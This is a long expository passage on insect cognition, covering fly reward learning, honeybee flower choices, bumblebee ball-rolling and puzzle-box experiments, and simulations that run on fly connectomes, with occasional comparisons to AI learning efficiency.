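In the first row of the table, the fly gets 45 rewards from 90 choices, so E is 0.5. Choices of A yield 0.67 rewards on average, which is 0.17 above E, so the synapses for A weaken and the fly accepts A more often. Choices of B yield 0.17 less than E, so the synapses for B strengthen. The synapses stop changing on average only when both smells yield the same reward per choice, as they do at 72 choices of A and 18 of B. Equal reward per choice is equivalent to the matching law, so a fly that uses this rule ends up matching without comparing the two smells directly.

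Without E, rewards weaken synapses and nothing strengthens them. The synapses for A weaken faster, but those for B also weaken until both reach their minimum, and the fly then accepts both smells equally. In simulations, Rajagopalan and colleagues found that the rule without E led to this equal acceptance, while the rule with E produced matching. When they fitted both rules to real flies, the rule with E predicted choices better on average. The rule without E fitted a few flies better, and these tended to match less closely.

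The team then tried to remove the expectation by using light to activate the reward dopamine neurons directly instead of the sugar sensors, so that every reward produced the same dopamine signal however predictable it was. Under the simple rule, a fly that is always rewarded for choosing one smell still never learns to reject the other. If it meets the other smell first on half the trials and accepts it half the time, it should choose the rewarded smell about 75% of the time. The flies levelled off at about that rate. The rule predicts no preference when the two smells are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, and the flies showed no significant one.

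Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* that activating all of a fly's reward dopamine neurons repels it at the time, though the fly is later attracted to the associated cue. Some of the weak preference in the arena could therefore reflect an unpleasant reward rather than a missing expectation. But it would be a coincidence if unpleasantness produced the plateaus that the simple rule predicts, so the expectation account remains more likely.

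However, the evidence for the rule comes from behaviour, and nobody recorded the dopamine neurons during this task. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, considers the mushroom body's learning rule an open question. One reason for doubt is blocking. If a smell already predicts sugar, R − E is zero, so by this rule the animal should learn nothing about a second smell added to the first. Experiments have found blocking in crickets when the two cues involve different senses, but not in flies, and the results for bees didn't clearly hold up under careful controls. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors in a model*, showed in simulations that a circuit can learn from prediction errors without showing blocking. In their model, the output neurons supply the expectation by sending signals back to the dopamine neurons. Anatomists have found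 many such connections in the fly.

Flies also seem to forget options they no longer use. In *Reward foraging task and model-based analysis reveal how fruit flies learn value*, Seidenbecher, Sanders and colleagues (2020) let flies walk back and forth along a short track and gave some of them artificial sugar at one end. A model in which the value of a place fades while the fly stays away fitted the flies' returns better than one in which the value stays fixed until the next visit. Forgetting wastes information if food sources are stable, but it makes sense if they change, as when flowers dry up.

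All of this is Q-type learning, in which the animal stores how good an option has been. The flies learned which smells led to reward, and their choices determined what they got. That doesn't show that they represented sugar as the outcome or would have stopped choosing those smells once sugar lost its appeal. The artificial reward never made them full, so the experiment could not test this.

### How a bee accepts or rejects a flower

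A foraging bee usually inspects one flower at a time, and either lands or flies on. MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, trained 20 honeybees over 18 visits to a flight arena. On each visit a bee found small disks of two colours and could sample as many as she liked. Disks of one colour held sugar solution, and disks of the other held bitter quinine. The experiment used five colours, which offered sugar on 100%, 66%, 50%, 33% and 0% of the visits on which they appeared. In the later tests, every disk held plain water.

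When the bees had to choose between the best and worst colours, they turned away more often than they landed, and their landings were more accurate than their rejections. They landed on the right colour sooner than on the wrong one, the reverse of the usual pattern, in which extra time improves accuracy. MaBouDi and colleagues explain this by proposing that a bee needs very strong evidence to land quickly but accepts weaker evidence the longer she hovers. That could be sensible, since spiders and mantids ambush bees on flowers and hovering uses energy.

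The low accuracy of rejections deserves less weight. There were several disks of each colour, so a bee that passed over one good disk and landed on the next had not necessarily made a mistake.

The finding about speed also conflicts with earlier work, in which bees that decided faster made more errors. *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning*, a 2013 bumblebee study, found that individuals were consistent, with quick deciders at trial 14 still quick at trial 29. MaBouDi and colleagues point out that an earlier bumblebee experiment timed flights between flowers and didn't record rejections. That may explain part of the disagreement, but their own honeybees did worse if they took longer before their first landing (a correlation of −0.55), so the results conflict even when individuals are compared. The species also differ, since the earlier experiments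 used bumblebees.

The team built a series of models to find out how little circuitry these decisions need. In the simplest, one pool of cells gathers evidence for landing and another gathers evidence for turning away, and whichever reaches a threshold first determines the choice. It couldn't tell good colours from bad. Letting each pool inhibit the other produced more rejections but no better choices. Adding learned signals about each colour instead let the model choose well but made landings and rejections equally accurate. Only a model with both features behaved like the bees. The mushroom body could supply the learned signals, though nobody has shown that a bee's brain contains the two pools.

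The learned signals can appear quickly. Strube-Bloss and colleagues recorded from 75 of the bee's mushroom body output neurons and found that the neurons as a group distinguished smells best between 84 and 120 milliseconds after a smell arrived. The projection neurons that feed the circuit took longer to reach their peak.

Hernández, García and colleagues (2025) report in *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness* that how accurately honeybees choose between two flowers depends on how different the flowers look and on whether the nectar supply is rising or falling.

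### Dopamine outside the fly

The fly's learning rule may not apply unchanged to bees, because bees signal sugar partly with a different chemical. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* describes a single honeybee neuron, VUMmx1, that responds to sugar and probably releases octopamine. When researchers activated this neuron just after a smell, the bee learned the smell as if it had received sugar. Activating it before the smell had no such effect.

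In bees, dopamine seems to act more on the urge to forage. *The role of dopamine in foraging decisions in social insects* (Ye, Kamhi and Gordon, 2025) reviews studies in which a honeybee's brain dopamine was higher when she was more motivated to forage and fell within seconds after she found food. Meeting a predator, or a nestmate that had met one, lowered both dopamine and foraging. Drugs that raised dopamine restored foraging.

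Desert harvester ants face a different risk because they lose water while they search for seeds. The colony gets water back by digesting the fats in the seeds. Before leaving again, a forager waits until she has met enough returning ants that carry food. Each contact adds to a tally that fades with time, rather like the running average E, except that the rewards are other ants' finds. In dry weather, foragers of some colonies stay in and those of others keep going out. This difference persists for years, though workers live only one year, so the colonies probably inherit it through the queen and her mates. Feeding ants dopamine made them forage more, especially in colonies whose foragers stay in when it is dry.

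### How many tries a bee needs

Bees learn simple associations from very little experience. A harnessed bee can form a memory of a smell after one pairing with sugar, and experimenters erased that memory by cooling parts of the brain shortly afterwards. In *The impact of landscape complexity and composition on honey bee visual learning* (2025), just over 400 of 934 honeybees chose a yellow strip with sugar over a blue one on their first trial, and just over 600 did on their fifth. MaBouDi's bees learned to rank colours in 18 visits, and Rajagopalan's flies needed 15 to 20 choices to adapt to new odds of reward. Reinforcement learning agents that start from random weights usually need far more tries, even for simple games.

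Zador's objection is that evolution did much of the bee's training beforehand. A newly emerged bee already treats sugar as a reward. The fly's connections onto Kenyon cells are nearly random, but Parnas and colleagues note that inputs related to food smells converge on the same cells more often than chance would predict, which should make it easier for the fly to treat similar foods alike. If training includes the computation of every ancestor, as in Cotra's evolution anchor, a bee has had more training than any AI model.

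Evolution can't have supplied the answers, though, because no ancestor of these flies could have known which of two laboratory chemicals would lead to a reward in the next 80 trials. The flies inherited a code that keeps smells apart, a signal for reward and a rule for connecting them.

An AI model that has already trained on related material is therefore a fairer comparison than one that starts from nothing. After its earlier training, the image model that Shor compared with bees needed only one example of each new category. Counting only tries on the new task, it learned at least as fast as the bees. But a bee needs far less experience in her own lifetime than the model does to become ready for such learning.

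## How flexibly bees solve new problems

Foraging draws on skills that bees have needed for millions of years. To test whether bees can also solve problems their ancestors never faced, researchers give them tasks that don't occur in nature. The most ambitious so far copies an experiment by the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who more than a century ago hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees and watched them stack boxes to get it. In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues at Finnish universities reported in *Science* that bumblebees can solve a version with a ball and a flower.

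### A ball under a flower

The flower was a blue ring that held sugar solution, and the ball was a light piece of Styrofoam. Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, describes a round arena about 10 centimetres wide and 3.2 high. Bees could walk in it but not fly, and a bee standing on the floor couldn't reach the ceiling. The preparation had two stages:

1. The flower was on the floor with the ball near it, so the bees learned that blue meant sugar and that the ball was harmless.
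2. The ball covered the flower, and the bees had to push it off to drink.

For the test, the team moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits that each fitted the ball. Each bee got one try of up to 15 minutes. About 75% of the prepared bees rolled the ball into the right pit, climbed onto it and reached the flower. Bees familiar with the flower but not the ball failed, as did bees familiar with neither.

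Bumblebees roll small balls even without a reward. In MPR News' *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola acknowledges that bees might solve this version by playing with the ball and getting lucky. A ball that drops into a random pit has a 25% chance of landing in the right one, and if the bee keeps rolling it out again, the chance of success within five drops is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). The failure of the other two groups doesn't rule this out, because bees that had never encountered the ball may have been too wary to roll it.

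The team therefore hid the flower. In one version, a wall stood between the flower and the ball, so a bee had to find the flower, go back for the ball, bring it through a small opening and drop it into the pit. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees (73%) solved this version.

The most demanding version had two hidden compartments, with the flower in only one of them. The bees could explore beforehand but couldn't see the flower from where the ball started or while moving it. According to EARA, a European association that promotes public understanding of animal research, 23 of 30 bees took the ball to the right place on their first try. If bees chose a compartment at random, a result at least that good would occur in about one in 380 experiments. Bees that had spent longer exploring the flower's compartment were more likely to succeed,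 and nothing else the team measured predicted success.

That is good evidence that the bees remembered where the flower was and took the ball there, but weaker evidence about why they did so. The team's data record, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), counts a bee as successful in this version if the ball ended up in the correct compartment, whether or not she climbed on it. The team also recorded whether each bee inspected the compartments between pushes, so a bee could have refreshed her memory partway through. The walls stopped bees from steering by sight of the flower, but did not force them to work from a plan.

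### What the bees already knew

Bhambore and colleagues conclude that the bees' actions were goal-directed, but they don't claim that bees reason like people. The study doesn't describe the behaviour as "tool use", though Bhambore and Loukola have both called the ball a tool when describing the work to the public. Bhambore says in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* that nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball.

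That is hard to reconcile with the second stage of preparation, in which bees earned sugar by pushing a ball. The new part of their behavior was bringing a ball to a flower and climbing on the ball, which nobody had trained them to do.

In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, the evolutionary biologist Nichola Raihani finds the versions with barriers hard to dismiss, but points out that bees that weren't trained to push the ball never solved the problem. Raihani infers that success depends on a learned link between moving the ball and getting food, and that bees can't reason their way to the solution without it.

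This may be right, but the comparison groups can't show it. As Prisco describes them, the bees that knew only the flower had missed the ball-pushing stage and had also had no chance to get used to the ball. Loukola favours the second explanation, saying that bees need only lose their fear of the ball and learn that blue means sugar. To decide between the two explanations, the team would need bees that had met a harmless ball and a rewarding flower separately but had never pushed the ball off the flower.

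The learned link also doesn't include where to take the ball. In training, the bees pushed it away from the flower, so a bee that repeated that movement would have moved the ball the wrong way.

Most of the results fit a simple account in which the bee remembers where she found the blue ring and heads for it, much as she would head for a feeder. She brings the ball because moving a ball has earned her a reward before. When she arrives and the flower is overhead, she climbs the only thing she can. She never needs to foresee that the ball will raise her to the flower. If this account is right, she would bring the ball even when it was no use, for example if the flower hung low enough to reach from the floor, whereas a bee that understood the problem would leave it behind. Bhambore's team hopes to run a related test of whether bees pick out an object that works from others that don't.

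Bhambore told Kovac (2026), in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, that a very few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The team recorded them as failures and left the behaviour out of the paper. These bees were after the flower and tried another way to reach it, which a ball-rolling habit wouldn't produce. This counts against the simple account, but there were too few of these bees to settle the question.

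Lars Chittka, a behavioural ecologist at Queen Mary University of London who has worked with Loukola, compared the bees to a person who sees that a light bulb needs changing and fetches a ladder from another room. The person fetches the ladder to reach the bulb, but the experiments don't show whether the bees bring the ball because of what it will do.

### Strings, balls and boxes

Chittka's group had set bumblebees artificial problems for years before this. In 2016 Sylvain Alem and colleagues put artificial flowers under clear plastic and attached strings, so that a bee could pull a flower out and get the sugar inside. Very few bees worked this out alone. Most learned it when the team trained them in small steps, and untrained bees could learn it by watching a trained one.

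Alem's team then coiled the strings so that the first tugs didn't move the flower, and bees with no experience of strings failed. Bees had apparently been learning to pull strings by perceptual feedback, repeating whatever brought the flower visibly closer. The walls in the 2026 experiment rule out this explanation, because pushing a ball behind a wall doesn't bring the flower any closer.

In a 2017 study, Loukola, Chittka and others trained some bumblebees to move a ball to the centre of a platform for a reward, with all but the farthest of three balls fixed in place. Other bees watched, then tried the task with all three balls loose. Most of them used the nearest ball, a shortcut the trained bees had never been able to take. Chittka told The World (2017) that the most remarkable part was how bees with no experience of the task learned it from their sisters. According to QMUL's *Ball-rolling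 bees reveal complex learning*, he also thought the study had disproved the idea that small brains limit insects to simple learning. The shortcut shows that the observers weren't copying movements. It is less clear that they understood the task better than the trained bees did, because a bee that had learned to get a ball to the centre and wanted to save effort would make the same choice.

Learning from others matters more when a task includes an unrewarded step. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) gave bumblebee colonies a box that a bee could open by pushing a tab (*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*). Some bees opened it without seeing it done, but they were much less proficient than bees with a trained demonstrator.

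*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and Wilson, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push a second, and only the second led to sugar. No bee solved it alone, although some colonies had access to it for many days. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. Yet a third of the untrained bees that foraged with a demonstrator learned both steps, without ever getting a reward for the first.

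Most of Bhambore's bees found a way to roll a ball and climb it within 15 minutes, while bees can't find a two-step solution in days. The difference is probably that moving a ball had already earned Bhambore's bees a reward. A bee that keeps only a running value for each act has no reason to repeat a push that brought nothing, so it never reaches the second tab. This supports Raihani's reading of the 2026 result, though it comes from a different task. It also suggests that a demonstrator may help because the sight of another bee at the first tab makes that tab attractive, in which case the observer need not understand why the tab matters.

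### Making the reward worthless

None of these bumblebee experiments changed how much the bees wanted the sugar, so none shows whether the bees' actions depended on its current value, as goal-directed actions must. Nobody appears to have published a full outcome devaluation test of a learned action in bees or flies.

The closest experiment was on a beetle. In *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024) taught 27 mealworms that one arm of a Y-shaped maze led to a slice of apple. The next day, 20 of them still chose that arm at least four times out of five, and the researchers divided these 20 into two groups of ten.

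Away from the maze, one group ate apple and then got a drop of lemon in the mouth, which mealworms dislike. The other group got the lemon after eating wheat bran. Two or three pairings were enough to make the larvae avoid that food. The team then returned all the larvae to the maze and gave no food. On the first try, none of the larvae that had tasted lemon after apple went to the apple arm, while all of the others did. Over five tries, the apple-and-lemon group chose the apple arm 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the other group.

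Both groups had tasted lemon, so a bad experience alone can't explain the difference between them. The difference also appeared before the larvae could learn anything new in the maze. In a separate pilot, larvae that had been put off one food still ate another.

A larva might still avoid the arm because it links the place with apple, without representing its own turn as the cause. Dissegna and colleagues think this unlikely because the two arms were identical. They add that if approaching the arm were only a conditioned response, the result would be even more remarkable. That seems wrong, because rats also reduce conditioned responses to a signal when the food it predicts loses its value. The team also counted larvae that reached neither end within five minutes as having avoided the apple arm, so some of the difference may come from reluctance to move. The experiment tested one action and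 one valued food, with ten larvae in each group, so it makes goal-directed action in an insect plausible but does not establish it.

Experiments on honeybees have devalued sugar, but they tested a reflex. A harnessed bee sticks out its tongue when sugar touches its antennae, and after training it does the same for a smell that came with sugar. In *Toxic but Drank*, the experimenters taught bees such a smell and then, four times, touched their antennae with sugar and fed them a bitter or otherwise unpleasant compound. Afterwards the bees responded less to the sugar and to the smell, even though the smell hadn't been present during the unpleasant meals. They may have responded less to the smell because they now valued the sugar less, or because they had learned not to stick out their tongues, which they had been doing when they got the bad food. Dissegna and colleagues raise the second explanation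 as an objection to a similar bee study from 2020.

The closest evidence in flies is that hungry flies follow a smell they learned to link with sugar, while well-fed flies mostly ignore it. But fullness reduces interest in every kind of food, so this doesn't isolate the value of one reward.

The puzzle boxes would suit an outcome devaluation test on bumblebees. A bee could learn to push one tab for lemon-scented sugar and another for mint-scented sugar. Away from the box, it would then drink one of the two mixed with quinine. Finally, it would face both tabs with no reward behind either. The test would work best after a few dozen pushes, before a habit can form.

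### Counting with four neurons

Bees can count a few items, which people once took as a sign of sophisticated thought. Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka (2019) investigated how simple a network could do this, and simulated one with just four neurons that could estimate the number of items in a display.

Counting is easier for a network that receives items one at a time. Bees fly close to a display and inspect the items one after another, whereas a person takes in a small group at a glance. Counting at a glance is hard because a network has to recognise each item whatever its position, size and shape. An inspecting bee gets a series of changes from light to dark and back, one for each item. The network needs to respond to each change, keep a running total and compare it with a stored value.

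Such a counter would also confuse neighbouring numbers more often as they get larger, as animals do. Suppose each item adds 1 to the total, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. The errors accumulate, so after n items the total is off by about 0.2 × √n. A bee that treats anything above 2.5 as three would confuse two items with three about 6% of the time. With a cut-off of 8.5, it would confuse eight with nine about 20% of the time.

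People judge a task's difficulty by how they would do it themselves, and this affects how they interpret the ball experiment. Fetching a step to stand on feels like insight to a person, but a bee may do it by remembering a place and repeating a rewarded habit. How conspicuous the objects are can also change the conclusions researchers draw about an invertebrate's abilities (Chow, 2022), and bumblebees notice blue easily.

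Bees don't necessarily do things the simple way. Four neurons can count, but that isn't evidence that a bee counts with four neurons. In *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, Gallo and Chittka (2018) make this point about models of honeycomb building, which they compare to photographing a piece of embroidery and claiming to know how someone made it. They also argue that a long list of fixed responses, one for each odd situation a researcher can invent, may be a more complicated explanation than a bee with some idea of the result it wants. That is a fair argument when the list is long, but the ball task needs only about three such responses.

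### Where the flexibility runs out

Bees seem to have trouble with chains of new steps. The two-step box is the clearest case, because the bees had plenty of time and motivation and could all physically perform the first step. The 2026 task looks longer, because the bees had to fetch a ball, get it through an opening, fill a pit and climb, but they had practised pushing and didn't need to learn how to climb. Nobody has shown a bee combining three or four steps when none of them had been rewarded or come naturally, but hardly anyone has tried. Loukola told MPR News that researchers need cleverer set-ups to find the limits.

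Bees can transfer what they have learned from one sense to another. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose the smell that matched a sample, and the bees then matched colours without further training. In both cases, though, the bee had the same task, which was to pick one of two arms of a maze for sugar. There is no good evidence of a bee using something she learned at flowers to solve a problem in defending or building the nest. Language models routinely apply a method from one subject to a question in another, and many of the agentic abilities that people worry about depend on this kind of transfer.

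Planning for situations that aren't present is harder to assess. In the hidden-flower test, a bee remembers a place a few centimetres away for a few minutes, in an arena she has already explored. Bees remember a feeder for days, but remembering where they found food is different from preparing for a future need.

The best candidate for real foresight in bees is an observation the Swiss naturalist François Huber made more than two hundred years ago. Huber noticed that honeybees dislike attaching their comb to glass. He gave a colony a hive with a glass roof and floor, so the bees built sideways from one wooden wall towards the other. Before they reached it, he covered the far wall with glass. The bees turned the comb by 90° and built towards bare wood.

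Gallo and Chittka work out from Huber's description that the comb's edge was at least 5 centimetres from the glass, which is at least half a day's building. The bees must therefore have responded to where the comb would end up. Scouts may have touched the far wall and somehow told the others it was unsuitable. Huber also described a colony that reinforced the attachments of its other combs after one fell in winter.

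If these reports hold up, the bees in them did something that no bee has yet done in an arena with a ball. But the winter repair is a single anecdote, and nobody recorded which bees did what in the glass experiments. Any planning may also have been done by the colony rather than by any one bee. Gallo and Chittka call for a modern replication with cameras that can follow individual builders.

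## What wiring contributes when network size is held fixed

With a connectome, researchers can reconnect an insect's neurons at random in a computer simulation and see roughly which abilities survive, which nobody can do in a live bee. They compare the simulated network with a rewired control that has the same neurons and the same number of connections but shuffled partners. Because the two networks are the same size, any difference in what they can do must come from which neurons connect to which.

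Suppose neuron A excites B through 10 synapses, and C inhibits D through 3. After a shuffle, A might excite D through 10 synapses while C inhibits B through 3. A and C each still send one connection of the same strength and sign. B and D each still receive one connection, but its strength and sign have changed.

Shuffling all of a brain's connections also scrambles its division into regions, its left and right sides, and its routes from the senses to the legs. If the rewired network fails, the wiring must have mattered, but we can't tell whether the fine detail mattered or only the broad layout.

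### An untrained fly brain in a simulated body

In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues ran this test on their simulated network of the female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training any of it first. The simulated neurons are very simple and all have the same properties. Each rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and sends a spike if incoming signals raise its voltage to −45 mV. A spike that arrives through n synapses adds n × 0.275 mV to the receiving neuron's input, or subtracts it if the sender probably releases an inhibitory chemical. This input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The numbers come from an earlier fly brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who chose 0.275 because it let sugar activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

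The network controls a simulated fly body with jointed legs. Two hand-written rules link the brain to the body, and the program applies them every 50 milliseconds:

- The strength of the smell on each side of the head sets how fast that side's smell receptors fire. Dark objects that loom in the fly's view activate visual neurons that respond to approaching things.
- The leg motor neurons set how large each leg's steps are. The mushroom body's output neurons determine whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how sharply.

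The body model supplies the stepping rhythm. Twenty simulated flies each had 20 seconds to walk through each of nine arenas. Most of the arenas had walls, and together they held 32 odor sources.

| Condition | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired control | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 (7%) |
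| Program that knows where the sources are and stops at walls | 29.00 (91%) |

The worst fly with the measured wiring reached 27 sources, and the best rewired fly reached 11. Each rewired fly had a different shuffle, so the gap doesn't come from one unlucky arrangement. The rewired flies walked faster, but their paths were much less straight.

The team also recorded each fly's leg commands, then turned the fly 30° at the start and replayed the commands without using the network. These flies reached 2% of an arena's sources, while flies that started at the same angle with working senses reached 94%.

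### Why the rewired flies failed

A rough calculation shows why the shuffle does so much damage. In the measured wiring, the smell receptors make 203,937 synapses onto 616 projection neurons, or about 331 each. If the receptors fire 120 times a second, the average input to a projection neuron is

331 × 0.275 mV × 120 per second × 0.005 seconds ≈ 55 mV

A neuron needs only 7 mV to reach its threshold. The shuffle scatters these synapses, and the 172,141 that the receptors make onto neighbouring cells, across the whole network, at an average of about two per neuron. The same formula then gives about 0.4 mV, and the smell signal dies out almost immediately. In the fully recorded runs, 77% of mushroom body neurons were active in a typical time step with the measured wiring, compared with 2% with the shuffled wiring.

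The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because Shiu's team tuned synapse strength on a real connectome and nobody retuned it for the shuffled networks. This bias probably makes little difference here, because the rewired network would need synapses about twenty times as strong to get the signal past the first step, and synapses that strong would probably activate most of its other neurons too.

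The more serious limit is that the programmers wrote the output rule, which sets the direction the fly turns, and the connectome supplied only one number in it, the valence. The valence is the activity of the output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. The rule multiplies the valence by the difference in smell between left and right, so a fly with positive valence turns towards the smell. The valence was 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring.

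Minnick and colleagues tested how much this one number explains. In an arena with three sources behind a wall, flies with the measured wiring always reached all three, flies with a disconnected mushroom body reached none, and rewired flies averaged 0.10 sources. When the team fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand, flies with a disconnected mushroom body reached all three every time, and rewired flies averaged 2.55. For this task, a constant can replace the 4,608 disconnected neurons.

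The conclusion that "navigation comes from the measured wiring" is therefore too strong. The experiment does show that the measured wiring, without any tuning, carries a smell signal through four layers of neurons to the right place, and that shuffled wiring doesn't. That is impressive for a map with no measurements of how any neuron behaves.

The simulated fly still reached an average of 2.50 of the three sources after losing a random 20% of its neurons, but only 0.30 after losing half. Removing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses stopped it completely, but this also nearly silenced the leg motor neurons, so the test can't separate an effect on navigation from an effect on walking.

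### Pathways and smells that the map got wrong

Before they put the network in a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. They set the criteria for success in advance. Seven pathways passed, meaning that the target neurons responded, the response matched the animal's behaviour by the chosen measure, and it disappeared after a shuffle. For example, sugar receptors activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter receptors suppressed it. The sugar result is weak evidence, since Shiu's team had tuned the model to produce it.

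A pathway's share of its target's input synapses largely predicted whether it could activate the target. Every pathway that supplied at least 2% could do so at some level of stimulation, and the seven that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

The other failures point to things a connectome doesn't record. The giant fibre couldn't trigger the escape jump until the team manually added a connection equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side, to stand in for its missing electrical contacts.

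Steering went wrong for a different reason. In a living fly, the steering neuron DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs on that side. The simulated network is silent unless stimulated, so DNa02 had no leg activity to reduce and instead increased it, which turned the simulated body the wrong way. When the team gave every neuron a little random background activity, DNa02 did reduce the leg signal, but the reduction fell slightly short of the threshold they had set. DNa02 and the PFL3 cells that steer through it still count among the seven successes, because the test measured how strongly the legs on the driven side responded, not which way the fly turned.

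The simulation differed most from a living fly in how it encoded smells. A smell activated 68% of the simulated Kenyon cells, about ten times the share in a living fly. One class of neurons near the smell receptors excited the projection neurons, which excited them back, and this loop continued after the smell was gone. In a living fly, much of this excitation passes through electrical contacts instead. The team reduced the strength of this class of synapse to 15% of the original, which lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 6.1% for the main test smells.

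The navigation result didn't depend on this adjustment. Each arena contained only one kind of smell, so the fly never had to tell smells apart, and a code that responds almost identically to every smell was good enough.

### Turning approach into avoidance

Telling smells from no smell does matter for learning. Minnick and colleagues weakened the synapses from recently active Kenyon cells onto output neurons in the parts of the mushroom body that handle punishment, as dopamine does in a real fly. Before training, all 20 flies walked to the source of the smell. After six six-second training episodes, they all turned away. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33 because the output neurons that promote approach went quiet while those that promote avoidance did not.

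In the original network, however, flies that got the punishment signal without any smell also learned to avoid the smell. Two-thirds of their Kenyon cells were active all the time, so the punishment weakened the same synapses whether or not a smell was present. In the adjusted network, only flies that got the smell and the punishment together learned to avoid the smell, while the others still walked to its source.

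The reversal also depends on the hand-written output rule. When the team used the total activity of all the output neurons instead of the difference between the two kinds, 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the source. Experiments on real flies support using the difference, but the programmers chose that rule, and they also delivered the punishment signal directly instead of letting the network's own dopamine neurons produce it.

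### Training a controller on the fly's wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, took a different approach. They fixed the wiring of the female fly brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues had mapped, and trained everything around it. Their network, FlyGM, controls a simulated fly as follows:

1. A small trained network compresses the fly's 1,253 sensory inputs, such as joint angles, touch and vision, and passes the result to the brain's input neurons.
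2. Each neuron holds 32 numbers. It adds up the numbers of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count and with a minus sign for inhibitory neurons.
3. A trained formula turns this sum into the neuron's new numbers. All neurons share the formula, but each also has a few trained values of its own that stand in for properties the connectome doesn't record.
4. After four rounds of this, another trained network converts the output neurons' numbers into 59 commands for the muscles and feet.

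FlyGM first learned to copy an ordinary neural network that already controlled the fly's body well, then practised walking with reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained several other networks in the same way and measured how many degrees each fly's heading strayed from its target. The hardest turn was 7 radians a second, which is more than one full rotation per second.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
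|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with signs and synapse counts | 4.96 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Connectome, all connections equal | 4.91 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Connectome, all connections equal, no trained values for individual neurons | 5.00 | 8.52 | 13.23 |
| Rewired control, all connections equal | 7.84 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary network with more parameters | 6.76 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Random graph, all connections equal | 12.11 | 17.45 | 125.36 |

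At the hardest turn, the figures are 8.29 degrees for FlyGM and 13.55 for the rewired control. This comparison isn't quite fair, because FlyGM had signs and synapse counts while the control treated all connections as equal. The fair comparison uses the second row. About half of FlyGM's 5.3-degree advantage (2.6 degrees) comes from which neurons connect to which, and the rest from the signs and strengths of those connections. For walking straight, the whole advantage comes from which neurons connect to which.

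The random graph has the same number of neurons and connections as the others but spreads the connections evenly. The rewired control keeps the brain's highly connected and sparsely connected neurons but changes which neurons connect to each other. At the hardest turn, the error is 125 degrees with the random graph, which means the fly has lost control, and 13.55 degrees with the rewired control. Keeping the brain's original connections reduces the error by only another 2.6 degrees. Much of the wiring's contribution may therefore come from a fairly crude property, that some neurons have far more connections than others.

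Some of the signs that helped FlyGM were also wrong. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, while Minnick and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, which is how it acts in the part of the fly's brain where researchers have measured it. FlyGM's trained parts could probably compensate for such mistakes, but an untrained network can't.

Imitation complicates the result further. The expert was an ordinary network with four layers of 512 neurons. The ordinary network in the table had the same design, except that it first compressed the inputs through a layer of 32. It should have been well suited to copying the expert, yet it did so less accurately than FlyGM. This suggests the training or the narrow input layer held it back, and more neurons wouldn't have helped much. Training without an expert would test the wiring more cleanly.

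The fly's wiring saved parameters but required much more arithmetic. The ordinary network has about 900,000 parameters, more than FlyGM, but only about 2,000 neurons. FlyGM keeps 32 numbers for each of its 139,255 neurons, about 4.5 million in total, and updates them four times for every command. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FlyGM is slower and needs more memory.

In another comparison, FlyGM earned 334 points of reward, while the best of five standard types of graph network earned 145. The standard networks were much smaller than FlyGM because the team used the largest version of each that would fit on one graphics card, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from that of size.

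### Insect designs on unfamiliar tasks

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether insect wiring also helps with tasks unrelated to insects. They used the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They left these connections unchanged and trained only the links that feed in a picture and read out an answer. The network recognised 98% of handwritten digits in the standard MNIST test set and 58% of small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. A network with the same number of trained parameters and a fixed random layer in the middle scored 97% and 52%.

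These are modest gains, and most of the learning happened outside the connectome. Connecting the 784 pixels of a digit to the larva's 430 sensory neurons takes about 337,000 trained weights, five times as many as the connectome has connections. The colour photographs take about twenty times as many. The larva's network also passes signals round several times, while the random network passes them through once. Yu and colleagues didn't test a rewired version of the larva's network, so the advantage could come from this looping rather than the particular wiring.

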